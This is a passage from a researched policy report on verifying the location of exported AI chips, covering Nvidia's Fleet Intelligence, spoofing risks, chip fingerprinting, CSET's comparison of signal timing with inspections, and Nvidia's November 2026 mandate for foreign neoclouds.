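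Nvidia's software can automatically remove machines from the dashboard once they have stopped reporting for a period the customer chooses, but the customer has to turn this feature on. The software keeps a list of the removed machines, and inventory reports still show them with the date of removal. An investigator with access to those reports could ask what had happened to the machines.

The alerts Nvidia describes go to the operator, or to a cloud company and its tenant. That is appropriate for hardware faults, but an operator involved in smuggling already knows why the chips are offline. Nvidia hosts the data and could look for suspicious gaps itself, but its product documents describe no such review and no procedure for telling BIS about missing chips.

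On some servers, Fleet Intelligence also collects data from the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that can keep working when the main operating system is off. The controller could help distinguish a crashed server from a missing one, because it might still respond after a crash but cannot respond once the server is unplugged. These records leave the public internet address blank, so Nvidia has one less clue about the server's location.

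### The Chinese suspicion of backdoors

American calls for location checks caused trouble for Nvidia in China before the company had released any location software. In 2025, according to the Reuters report, China's top cybersecurity regulator called Nvidia in for questioning about whether its products contained backdoors, hidden ways for the United States to bypass the chips' security features.

The regulator had some reason to ask, since the original Chip Security Act required a study that could have covered kill switches. A mechanism for disabling smuggled chips could in principle also disable lawfully purchased ones, including those in Chinese data centres.

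The dispute also threatened sales that Washington was about to permit. The week of the Reuters report, President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200 to China. Foreign policy experts told Reuters they doubted China would let its companies buy the chip. Nvidia had to show American legislators that it was acting against smuggling without giving Chinese officials another reason to distrust its products.

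In its blog post that week, Nvidia said its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". It also emphasised that customers would choose whether to install the new service, and that the agent would be open source and would only read data. For example, the agent can report that a GPU is too hot but cannot slow it down.

Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could build location verification without weakening its chips' security, a point The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* repeats. Timing a chip's reply does not require any control over the chip.

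The open-source agent partly addresses the Chinese concern, since a suspicious customer can check what it collects or decline to install it. But the agent's code cannot show whether the GPU's firmware, which is separate software, contains a backdoor. For that, customers mostly have to rely on Nvidia's denial or their own tests of the chips.

A foreign government could also object to the service even if it did not suspect a backdoor. An enrolled customer continuously sends an American company data on how many AI chips it has and how heavily it uses them. Nvidia says it also gathers anonymous data on faults from all users to learn to predict failures. The amount of computing a government laboratory or military contractor does might be more sensitive than the location of its data centre.

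### What Nvidia cannot do about a diverted chip

The promises Nvidia made to reassure customers also limit what it can do about smuggling. If a cloud company in Malaysia enrolled 1,000 Blackwell chips, then unplugged them and sold them to a buyer in Shenzhen, Nvidia might notice that they had gone offline. It would have their serial numbers and the date of their last report. It could ask the cloud company for an explanation, refuse to sell it more chips or inform BIS.

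Fleet Intelligence would give Nvidia no way to disable the chips, slow them down or make them report their new location. The agent cannot change a GPU's settings, and the chips work without it. The buyer in Shenzhen could erase the servers' disks and use the chips at full speed without contacting Nvidia's service. Nvidia could recognise the serial numbers if the buyer enrolled the chips, but a buyer of smuggled chips has good reason not to enrol them.

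An optional service is even less use against a company that plans to smuggle from the start, since it would never enrol its chips. Nvidia would receive no reports from them, so it could not notice the reports stopping or investigate the last one. In November 2026, Nvidia decided to make the agent compulsory for foreign neoclouds, which deals with this problem for the customers it covers. The requirement does not affect chips that smugglers divert before they reach a data centre, as allegedly happened in the Supermicro case.

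## How a location report could be falsified, and the defences of 2025 and 2026

A company that has enrolled its chips in a location service can divert a chip and then either make it appear to be where it should be or let it stop reporting. A false report will pass if the device key is no longer secret, if another machine sent the timed reply, if someone has altered the software, or if a landmark server gives false results.

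In 2024, IAPS distinguished three kinds of opponent that might falsify a chip's location. A minimally adversarial one, such as an American technology company, spends little on cheating and fears discovery. A covertly adversarial one, such as an international shell company, will spend a lot but still wants to stay hidden. An openly adversarial one, such as a hostile state's intelligence agency, doesn't care who finds out. Most chip smugglers are probably covertly adversarial. IAPS thought that even an imperfect check would deter many of them, because they would struggle to keep their false locations plausible all the time. IAPS compared the check to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through.

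The number of chips an attack works on also matters. Chinese universities paid about $30,000 for each restricted chip, so an attack that cost $10,000 per chip would equal a third of that price. An attack that cost $1 million to develop and worked on 10,000 chips would cost only $100 per chip.

### Getting the key out of the chip

If a smuggler extracts a chip's device key, another computer can use it to sign messages as if it were the chip. While the chip was in Shenzhen, a landmark server in Singapore could then get a prompt, valid reply from a computer in Singapore. The server would correctly measure the delay to that computer and attribute it to the chip.

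Nvidia did not design its confidential computing features to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, according to a company white paper that Tee and Happel cite. Smugglers have that access, since they own the machines and can take them apart.

Tee and Happel mention laboratory instruments that might extract a key, but they did not test them on an Nvidia chip or estimate the cost. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to extract each one separately and might ruin some chips, so the method would suit a government hiding a few chips better than a trader with thousands. A firmware flaw that exposed the keys would be far more dangerous, because the same attack could work on every chip with the flaw.

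In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on similar protections in server processors. It recovered secret signing keys using a device on the connection between the processor and its memory. The attack works on systems with DDR5, the newer type of memory, including several recent generations of Xeon server processors, according to Intel (2025). The two previous attacks worked only with older memory.

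According to SecurityWeek, the researchers said TEE.fail also breaks attestation for Nvidia GPUs, because Nvidia's system relies on a protected area of the server's main processor. The keys they recovered were in the processor's memory, not inside the GPU. The attack is therefore probably a greater threat to location products in which the processor signs for the GPU than to those in which the GPU signs for itself.

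The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. The researchers recommended software changes that would probably be expensive. AMD said it had no plans to fix the problem, and both AMD and Intel consider physical attacks outside what their products are meant to prevent. That may be reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre, but a location check has to work even when the chip's owner is the attacker.

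Better physical protection, such as a casing that erases the key when opened, could help. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call strong protection against tampering essential and want it to withstand well-resourced attackers, possibly including governments. Lucid's European testbed is due to try physical attacks of this kind but has published no results.

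### Recognising a chip by its physical quirks

Tee and Happel propose a way to identify a chip that does not depend on a stored key. Manufacturing leaves small differences even between chips of the same model. A hardware fingerprint is a measurement of such differences, and a smuggler who can copy a secret number cannot copy the physical chip. They presented the method at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. It works as follows:

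1. Before the chip is sold, the verifier chooses a set of random numbers, called seeds. It runs a test program on the chip with each seed and records the results.
2. After export, a trusted server sends the chip one of these seeds, which it has not used before.
3. The chip runs the program with that seed and returns the result.
4. The server compares the result with its record and checks how long the reply took.

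The test program makes the GPU's many parallel processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it finds there, which shows its place in the order. The order varies from chip to chip. The seed controls which part of each unit takes part and how long it waits, so a new seed produces a new race and a stored answer is useless. The program repeats the race many times and joins the results into one long list of numbers.

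To compare two fingerprints *a* and *b*, Tee and Happel add up the differences between their entries:

*D*(*a*, *b*) = Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|.

A small total suggests that both came from the same chip.

They rented 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the record made before sale and two as later checks. The record closest to a check belonged to the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they ran the check twice and used the better match, accuracy rose to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%). In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

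#### What would change with 10,000 chips

These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips make only 276 pairs that the program could confuse, while a fleet of 10,000 makes about 50 million. If the true error rate were 1.5%, the top of the confidence interval, 150 chips in that fleet would fail each round of checks, even if having more similar chips caused no extra mistakes. Tee and Happel expect a large fleet to need more runs, both before sale and at each check.

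A location check is easier than Tee and Happel's test in one respect: the server already knows which chip should be replying, so it has to compare the fingerprint with only that chip's record. But it then needs a rule for how large a difference to accept. They do not give one, and they found that two runs on the same chip occasionally differed a lot.

Registration could also be slow. A daily check for five years would use 1,825 seeds. With eight runs per seed at about 2.9 seconds each, registering one chip would take almost 12 hours. Weekly checks would cut this to under two hours.

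Timing is a bigger problem. If a 2.9-second run varies by 1%, the difference is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km through fibre and back, which is farther than from Singapore to Shenzhen. A smuggler who made the program run 1% faster would gain the same 29 milliseconds. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time must be consistent and hard to shorten, but they do not report how much it varied. Their program may be able to identify the chip that replied, but it is not yet suitable for locating it.

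They also have not established whether a fingerprint stays the same after a chip has been shipped, restarted, heated or used for years. Earlier research on tracking people through their web browsers offers only limited guidance. Bitdefender reports that in a study of 2,550 devices, adding GPU fingerprints to an existing tracking method raised the average tracking time from 17.5 to 28 days. Those devices had 1,605 different GPU configurations, which should make them easier to tell apart than 24 chips of one model. Browser changes may also have ended the tracking, so the figures do not show how quickly a GPU's own fingerprint changes.

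Finally, someone might learn to predict a chip's fingerprint without having the chip. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different test programs, so that a smuggler who had defeated all the known ones could still be caught by a new one. They also call for repeated testing by people trying to break the system, and say that inside knowledge of how GPUs work would help greatly. A commercial version would therefore be much easier to build with Nvidia's cooperation.

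### When another machine answers

Even if the key is safe, a landmark server can time the wrong machine if a product times unsigned messages separately from its identity check, as GeoComply's published design may do. One stand-in machine might be able to answer for thousands of chips. Faking the location of one chip could cost little more than renting a server, and the cost per chip would fall as the stand-in answered for more chips. This estimate is inferred from published designs, since nobody has publicly tested the attack on a commercial product.

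The main defence is to make the AI chip sign every timed message, as in the 2024 IAPS design. Some newer products also combine the server's main processor and the AI chip in one unit. According to the IAPS follow-up, which has no named author, this helps because a smuggler can't put the two in different countries.

Signing does not stop a smuggler from using a fast private line to make a chip appear closer than it is, unless the server calculates the chip's maximum distance using the speed of light in a vacuum. IAPS estimated that leasing such a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Shared among 1,000 chips, even the higher figure is only $117 per chip each month.

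A registry of where each chip should be makes this kind of cheating harder. IAPS thought a false location would have to be within several hundred kilometres of the true one to reliably escape notice. A smuggler in Kaliningrad would need chips registered somewhere nearby, such as Gdansk. Chips registered in Canada would be much less useful to a buyer in South Africa.

### Altered software

Altering the software on the owner's machine cannot change the clock when the landmark server does the timing. Altered software matters much more when a product relies on information that the machine reports about itself, such as a serial number or a location the owner typed in. Once someone has altered the program, they can copy it to thousands of servers with almost no effort.

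A designer can make a location report harder to falsify by building the signing function into a part of the system that the owner cannot easily change. Mark Dalton's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (R Street Institute, 2026) summarises CSET's comparison of three options. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure, while new hardware is the most secure but would not be in chips already in use. CSET recommended the middle option, firmware, which Dalton considers the least bad of the three.

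To falsify a report made by firmware, a cheat would probably have to find a flaw instead of just editing a program. But one flaw could affect every chip of the same model until Nvidia fixed it, and a smuggler would have no reason to install the fix. Attestation can help because it includes the firmware version, so an exporter could refuse reports from chips with old firmware.

Outsiders can't easily judge how likely such flaws are. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study, had to piece together how the system works from fragmented and incomplete information. Only the software that connects the operating system to the GPU was open source. The researchers had to make informed guesses about some of the parts they could not test. They reported their security findings to Nvidia.

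### Dishonest landmark servers

A landmark server is an ordinary computer, so someone could break into it and make it report false times. For example, a compromised server in Singapore could report that a chip replied within 3 milliseconds when the chip was actually in Shenzhen. Slow replies to uncompromised servers elsewhere would not disprove the report, because a chip in Singapore could also have a poor connection.

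IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmark servers shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. In a network of 500 servers, a third would be 167, but only a few may be close enough to any particular chip to verify its location. If a system accepts a single quick reply as proof, one compromised server could be enough to falsify the result.

Breaking into a landmark server may be expensive, but a smuggler who does it once can use the server to clear every chip it checks. An attack that is impractical for one chip could therefore be cheap per chip when spread over thousands. Servers inside China would be especially exposed because Chinese agencies could get physical access to them. Adding landmarks near a sensitive border improves accuracy but creates more machines to protect.

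One defence is to require quick replies from two servers under different operators before clearing a chip. The landmarks can also time one another, as GeoComply proposes. The IAPS follow-up recommends a method for combining measurements that stays accurate when some of the servers report false measurements. It also recommends running the timing software in protected hardware that can attest to the software. TEE.fail attacked the same kind of hardware, but a landmark's operator, unlike a smuggler, would want to keep attackers away from the machine.

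### What a silent chip shows

Disconnecting a chip is easier than any of these attacks and costs nothing, but it leaves a gap in the location reports, which investigators then have to distinguish from gaps with innocent causes.

To see how the evidence changes over time, suppose a cloud company in Malaysia has 10,000 chips. On one day, 300 are offline because of repairs, power work and network faults, and another 200 are offline because smugglers have taken them.

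| Time since the first count | Innocent chips still silent | Smuggled chips still silent | Smuggled share of silent chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 300 | 200 | 40% |
| One week | 30 | 200 | 87% |
| One month | 10 | 200 | 95% |

On the first day, an investigator who accused the owner of a silent chip would probably be wrong. After a month, nearly all the chips from the original group that are still silent have been smuggled, but the investigator can see only that 210 are silent, not how many of them were smuggled. If the company were honest, about ten would still be silent, perhaps because they had broken or the company had retired them. The evidence of smuggling is the difference between 210 and that expected number.

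Tracking individual chips is better than counting how many are online. A smuggler who removed a few chips each day might not noticeably change the daily total, but the list of chips that had been silent for a month would still grow. IAPS suggests checking timing records for a lasting change in a chip's usual response time. Such a change may mean that someone has moved the chip, though a new network connection could have the same effect.

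The investigator could then ask to see the 210 chips. If each server holds eight, they would fill about 26 servers, few enough to inspect. A video call would be cheaper than a visit, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a company could stage the call or fake the video with AI.

Some chips may not reply to location checks for long periods even though nobody is hiding them. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Some secure data centres have no connection to outside networks, so their chips would never reply. Their owners would have to rely on audits or company statements, which CAIS Action Fund notes are among the Chip Security Act's options.

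Missing location reports are useful to investigators only if they have consequences. An established cloud company may lose access to new chips if it can't explain where the old ones went. A shell company set up for a single shipment could disappear once its chips stop reporting. Even then, the missing reports would give BIS a lead on the companies that handled the shipment. Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET describes such leads as one of the two main benefits of location checks. The other is that smugglers have to spend money to evade the checks, though Feldgoise said nobody can know exactly how much smuggling this would deter.

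### Would tracking create a new target?

Location checks could also give attackers new ways to harm lawful owners of AI chips. Dalton makes this argument against the Chip Security Act for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He identifies two new attack surfaces (parts of a system that an attacker could try to exploit).

The first is the protected area of the chip that isolates customers' data and holds the attestation keys. Dalton argues that adding a communication path to this area for location checks would endanger the data it is supposed to protect. The second is the network of 39 to 500 landmark servers, which would be connected to every tracked chip. Attackers could flood the network with traffic to stop the checks or interfere with the delays it measures. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly warns that location beacons, GPS parts and features that "call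 home" would expose chips to manipulation.

CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies to this kind of objection that the necessary channels exist, because large cloud companies already use GPU attestation and a software update could extend it to location. The location software would run separately from customers' work and could not read their data or switch off the chip.

The reply is convincing about the chip itself if designers follow the IAPS approach. The server's main processor would handle the network connection, so the protected area would not need its own internet connection. The approach would not need beacons or GPS parts either.

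But CAIS Action Fund claims only that the update would introduce no new *hardware* vulnerabilities. New software can have flaws, and a legal requirement would spread any flaw to many chips. Data-centre owners would also have to let the landmark servers' messages through their firewalls. These servers would be new, and existing attestation channels would not protect them.

An attack that took the landmark servers offline could make thousands of honest owners appear to have stopped reporting, but it would not by itself damage a chip or reveal what it was computing. The IAPS follow-up proposes spreading the servers across many providers and regions and repeating the measurements, since most such attacks last only hours. The extra risk therefore seems manageable for a system that only signs and times short messages. It would be much greater if the system could also disable chips, because an attacker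 who took control of it could then shut down lawful data centres.

### How hard each type of product is to deceive

The table ranks the types of product from easiest to hardest to deceive. The order is an inference from published designs and laboratory attacks, because no public test has compared the commercial products.

| How the product finds the location | What a cheat has to overcome | Effort for one chip | Effort for thousands | Basis for the rating |
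|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner declares it | Nothing technical | Very low | Very low | Nvidia's instructions let owners enter locations |
| It looks up the internet address | The address database | Very low | Low | IAPS judged such methods insecure |
| It times messages but checks identity separately | The link between the two checks | Low | Low | Inference from the design |
| It times messages signed by the server's main processor | The processor's protections | Moderate to high | High if each server needs a separate attack | Inference from TEE.fail |
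| It times messages signed by the AI chip | The chip's own key | High | Very high, unless many chips share a flaw | Inference; Tee and Happel consider key extraction possible |
| It times signed messages and also checks a fingerprint | The key and the chip's physical quirks | Possibly highest | Possibly highest | Speculative; the fingerprint is still a prototype |

According to Tavenner, CSET's assessment found that inventory tools and methods based on a chip's network connections were not secure enough, which supports the low ratings at the top of the table. The ratings for the four timing methods assume honest landmark servers and a strict speed limit. If one server is compromised or the limit is generous, even a signed reply could be much easier to exploit.

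Based on Nvidia's documents, Fleet Intelligence belongs in the first row, or in the second if Nvidia also looks up internet addresses. It would move down the table if Nvidia confirmed that it times the chips' replies. GeoComply's published design could fit the third row or the fifth, depending on whether the chip signs each timed message. Lucid's could fit the third, fourth or fifth, because the company has not explained which key, if any, signs the messages its landmark servers time.

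## The October 2026 comparison of location checks with physical inspections

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, concluded in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) that checking a chip's location by signal timing is more cost-effective than physical inspection, although it has serious limitations. Such a check may be worth having even if smugglers can sometimes deceive it, provided that other checks catch fewer smuggled chips for the same money.

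### Why only two methods passed

Feldgoise told Tavenner that the study covered five categories of method:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the chips
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends chips to an inspector
- video inspections
- inventory management tools, which keep a record of an owner's chips
- geolocation mechanisms, which include satellite positioning, ping-based location verification and topology-based methods (these estimate a chip's location from the networks it connects to)

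CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, an outsider must be able to confirm the result, it must be precise enough to use and hard for smugglers to fake, and someone must be able to run the check repeatedly.

Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, because the owner of a smuggled chip can imitate satellite signals, stage a video or edit inventory records. Some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

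This is bad for companies that sell inventory software. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, so an exporter could not rely on an inventory tool alone. Fleet Intelligence seems to be an inventory tool, based on Nvidia's documentation. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act is more lenient than CSET's recommendation, because Commerce could accept a company's own statements that its chips are accounted for.

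### Ten million scenarios

To compare the two methods that passed, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, it modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. A simplified version of the comparison, which is not CSET's own formula, is

chips detected per dollar = *Ncp*/*C*,

where *N* is the number of diverted chips, *c* is the share of them that the method covers, *p* is the chance of detecting a chip that it covers, and *C* is the cost.

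Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of the scenarios, so the conclusion probably doesn't depend on one doubtful guess. But ten possible values for each of seven inputs are enough to make 10 million combinations, so the number of scenarios is less impressive than it sounds. The scenarios are the model's calculations rather than observations of real smuggling, and an error in the model's structure would affect them all.

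Signal timing probably does well because its costs grow slowly. A landmark server can check thousands of chips, and checking one more chip costs almost nothing, whereas inspectors have to travel to every site. Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate for the landmark servers is $12.5 million a year, under 3% of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027. They expect chip companies to set up the servers. They assess the overall burden of each method qualitatively and describe on-site inspections as labour-intensive and costly.

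### An illustration of the cost per detected chip

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the yearly cost of the landmark servers. Suppose exporters have registered 1 million chips at 1,000 foreign data centres, with 1,000 chips in each, and smugglers have emptied 20 of the data centres. Inspectors visit 200 randomly chosen data centres, but dummy servers fool them half the time. Signal timing covers all 1,000 data centres, but smugglers defeat it half the time.

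| | Random inspections | Signal timing |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $5 million (200 visits at $25,000) | $12.5 million |
| Emptied data centres covered | 4 | 20 |
| Emptied data centres detected | 2 | 10 |
| Diverted chips detected | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost per detected chip | $2,500 | $1,250 |

A failed signal-timing check is only a lead, so someone has to follow it up. Suppose 5% of the 980 honest data centres also fail the check because of faults or poor connections, and inspectors visit every data centre that fails. They would visit 49 honest data centres and 10 emptied ones, at an additional cost of $1.5 million. Detecting each chip would then cost about $1,400, still well below the cost with random inspections.

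### Assumptions that could reverse the result

In this example, signal timing would lose its advantage if half of the honest data centres failed the check, which might happen under a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum. An exporter can loosen the limit, but this makes deception easier. The exporter can also keep costs down by asking the owner for an explanation or a video call before paying for a visit.

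Evasion affects the comparison even more. With false alarms at 5%, signal timing costs less per detected chip than physical inspection as long as it catches more than about 28% of the diverted chips. If smugglers defeated it 90% of the time, each detected chip would cost about $6,900. An average cost per chip also leaves out the risk that signal timing could fail everywhere at once if all chips of one model shared a flaw, whereas a trick that fools one inspector does not automatically fool the rest.

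The number of chips covered also affects the comparison. If the programme covered only 100 data centres and two had been emptied, the full landmark network would cost $12,500 per detected chip before any follow-up, while random inspections would still cost $2,500. A smaller programme would need fewer servers, but it would still need some near every sensitive border. Inspections did not outperform location checks in any CSET scenario, so CSET's model must have used different assumptions from this small example.

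Finally, inspectors could use intelligence or industry tips to choose sites. If these led them to data centres twice as likely as a random site to have been emptied, their cost per detected chip would fall to $1,250, slightly less than the cost of signal timing with its follow-up visits. But BIS often lacks such information about chips overseas, and signal timing is one way to get it.

### What a timed reply leaves out

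CSET puts the accuracy of ping-based checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Tech Times. The method therefore cannot reliably tell nearby data centres apart. Even for a well-connected B200, Alpay and Alpay's location estimate was 44 km from the data centre.

A location check that is off by 20 miles can still show that a chip has moved from Singapore to Shenzhen. But it could miss a sale by a company in Singapore to one just across the strait in Malaysia. If the buyer planned to ship the chip on to China, investigators would have missed an early warning. An inspector reading serial numbers in the seller's building would notice that the chip was gone.

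CSET also objects that a ping cannot show who is using a chip, which might be a Chinese company renting it remotely. Inspectors who only counted chips would not learn this either, but they could ask for billing records and logs showing which customers used the chips.

### The options in the implementation guide

Avellar and Grunewald's guide, which IAPS published in August 2026, describes six location checks for chips that could be in use within about a year. The table compares the guide's ratings with CSET's assessment.

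| Method | Effectiveness, according to the guide | Access needed | Meets CSET's criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Not one of CSET's categories |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | No |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
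| Random requests to send in a chip | High | Relatively invasive | No |
| Signal timing | High | Not invasive | Yes |

The ratings reflect Avellar and Grunewald's judgement, not tests. A "high" rating is supposed to mean that even well-resourced groups linked to a state would find the method difficult to evade. That rating seems generous for signal timing because, according to the guide itself, smugglers could use fast private lines or take over landmark servers.

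#### Sending chips to an embassy

The guide and CSET differ most clearly on mail-in inspections. In the guide's version, BIS picks serial numbers at random from a registry, and the owners have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. If a chip doesn't arrive in time, BIS investigates.

A few requests can reveal a large theft. If a fifth of the chips in a data centre are missing, ten random requests have an 89% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, the chance is about 10%.

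CSET's doubts about security are reasonable, because a smuggler could move the right serial number to another chip or send a replica. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge both tricks and want embassy staff trained to recognise them. The deadline is also long enough that a smuggler who still had access to the requested chip might be able to bring it back in time, since a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours. That would be much harder for a middleman who had already sold the chips to several buyers in China.

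The guide expects little disruption for honest owners. It cites a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year because of faults. The guide concludes that random requests would add only a small fraction to this work, but that depends on how many chips BIS asks for. Ten requests a year to a data centre with 1,000 chips would be more than twice the number it would normally replace at that rate. Where the AI chip and the main processor form a single unit, the owner would have to send both. The guide suggests that BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock, but BIS would have to buy them first.

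#### Video inspections

Fixed cameras can watch a data centre continuously. The guide recommends placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one is filmed, and giving each a digital certificate to show where its footage came from. Nuclear inspectors already use sealed cameras to watch stored material.

In a walkthrough, an employee carries a camera and follows an auditor's directions, which might include holding up a code or opening a particular server. These unexpected requests make a prepared recording useless, but AI that can generate convincing video in real time could still be used to fool the auditor. A live video can also show a real room full of dummy servers.

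#### Better physical inspections

Physical inspections met CSET's criteria even though the Supermicro group had prepared dummy servers for one inspection. According to the guide's account of the indictment, one defendant also posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during that inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors get company representatives' names and credentials in advance, check them on arrival, look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and test whether the equipment works. Having a switched-on chip produce an attestation is an even stronger check, because a dummy cannot produce one.

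Inspectors also need an accurate list of the chips that should be at a site. Export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it has now. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in one special authorisation programme, and the guide suggests extending similar requirements to other owners. Surprise visits would also help, and Rehman makes this argument about the audits in the Chip Security Act.

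Inspections are intrusive as well as costly. The 2025 paper *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that they could start immediately but would require inspectors to enter data centres. A company with sensitive work or a secret site may prefer a remote check, which can be done without revealing more than a chip's general location.

Exporters could carry out some of these checks instead of BIS. Independent auditors could do others if BIS set up a system to accredit them, but no such system exists yet. Accrediting auditors would ease the shortage of government staff, but somebody would still have to pay for the visits.

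### How to combine inspections with signal timing

CSET favours signal timing with a small number of physical inspections, according to a summary on CSET's *export controls* page. Inspections never detected more chips per dollar, but a visit to a data centre where 500 chips have stopped replying is far more likely to find something than a random visit, and only a visit can show whether those chips are broken or gone.

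Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar arrangement. A practical version might work like this:

1. Landmark servers time signed replies from every installed chip each day.
2. The exporter asks the owner to explain any chip that is silent or too slow for several days.
3. If the explanation is unconvincing, an auditor directs a video walkthrough and picks the servers to open.
4. If doubts remain, inspectors visit at short notice and have selected chips sign a new random number while they watch.

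High-risk shipments would need a visit even without an alarm, because signal timing can't follow chips that are still in transit or storage.

Inspectors should also visit some data centres that pass every remote check. If they went only where chips had failed a remote check, they would never find a smuggler whose false replies passed the checks. If they visited 30 passing data centres at random and all the chips were there, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of passing data centres were cheating. But 30 visits would not reliably detect cheating if it were rare. In the earlier example, ten of the 941 data centres that passed had been emptied, and even inspectors who were never fooled would have only about a 27% chance of finding at least one of them.

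Nvidia plans to use both kinds of check. Voltgrid News reports that the company will continue to verify shipments at customers' sites while requiring foreign neoclouds to run Fleet Intelligence.

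## Who uses and pays for location checks, and Nvidia's mandate of November 2026

Until late 2026 Nvidia's customers could choose whether to run Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it "will require" the tool for "non-US Neocloud providers", so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The mandate adds users who did not ask for location checks, but it gives nobody a new reason to pay because Fleet Intelligence is free.

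### The terms of the mandate

Nvidia explained the requirement in one short paragraph that gave no start date and mentioned no penalty for refusing. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the mandate as already in force, but Nvidia used the future tense.

The paragraph also leaves open whether a neocloud must enrol the chips it already owns or only new ones. If the mandate covers existing chips, a company that has sold some of them to China will have to explain why it can't enrol them. If it covers only new chips, it won't help detect past smuggling.

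"Non-US" could refer to a company's headquarters or to its data centres. IREN, one of the first companies to try the service, has its headquarters in Sydney and data centres in Texas and Canada. The mandate would cover IREN's chips in Texas if the term refers to headquarters, and an American neocloud's chips in Malaysia if it refers to data centres.

Under either reading, many foreign buyers fall outside the mandate. A university, bank or engineering company that buys chips for its own use is not a neocloud, and neither is a reseller that never switches the chips on. A smuggler who needs a false end user could invent one that is not a neocloud.

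If a company refused, Nvidia could stop selling to it. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed went on importing Nvidia chips, worth $787 million in all, as reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The servers could have come through other companies in the supply chain, so this doesn't prove that Nvidia broke its own ban. It suggests that the threat of a ban would deter a neocloud only if server makers and resellers enforced the ban too.

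### How many chips the tool covers

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers "over 100,000" data-centre GPUs and that the number is growing. That is fewer than the 136,000 or more that Megaspeed alone had imported by Bloomberg's count, and about a fifth of the 466,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate. Nvidia's installed base also includes all the chips that stayed with lawful owners, so the service must cover a considerably smaller share of it.

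The figure also doesn't show how many of the chips are abroad. It includes customers who joined to find faulty hardware, and some of their data centres are in the United States, where a location check does little for export control. Comparing the number of enrolled chips in Southeast Asia with the number Nvidia's partners have shipped there would reveal much more about smuggling.

EconoTimes also reports, without giving a source, that Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays to estimate where chips are. Nvidia's announcement does not confirm this, and the company's published instructions let operators enter the location themselves. This matters more under a mandate, because a neocloud that wanted to hide where its chips are could comply by installing the agent and entering a false address. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*,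 the records then go into BIS audits.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Nvidia announced the mandate after three weeks of bad news about Megaspeed. On 16 November the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) commented on an open investigation, which is unusual, to "address inaccurate information circulating" about it.

The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), an AFP report, gives the Commerce and Justice departments' timeline. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list. That month, federal agents also inspected the company in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then one of its executives. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments promised to pursue "any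 criminal conduct that may have occurred", without alleging a particular crime.

The case became a crisis for Nvidia partly because of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. News reports revealed that he had had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and whom US officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. He told the Senate that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information.

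The affair made it much harder for Nvidia to ask Congress to trust its judgement of its customers, though it has no bearing on whether location checks work. A tool that produces records can partly replace that trust. Bloomberg's reporters, whom Stanciuc cites, described the compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

### Licences for five countries

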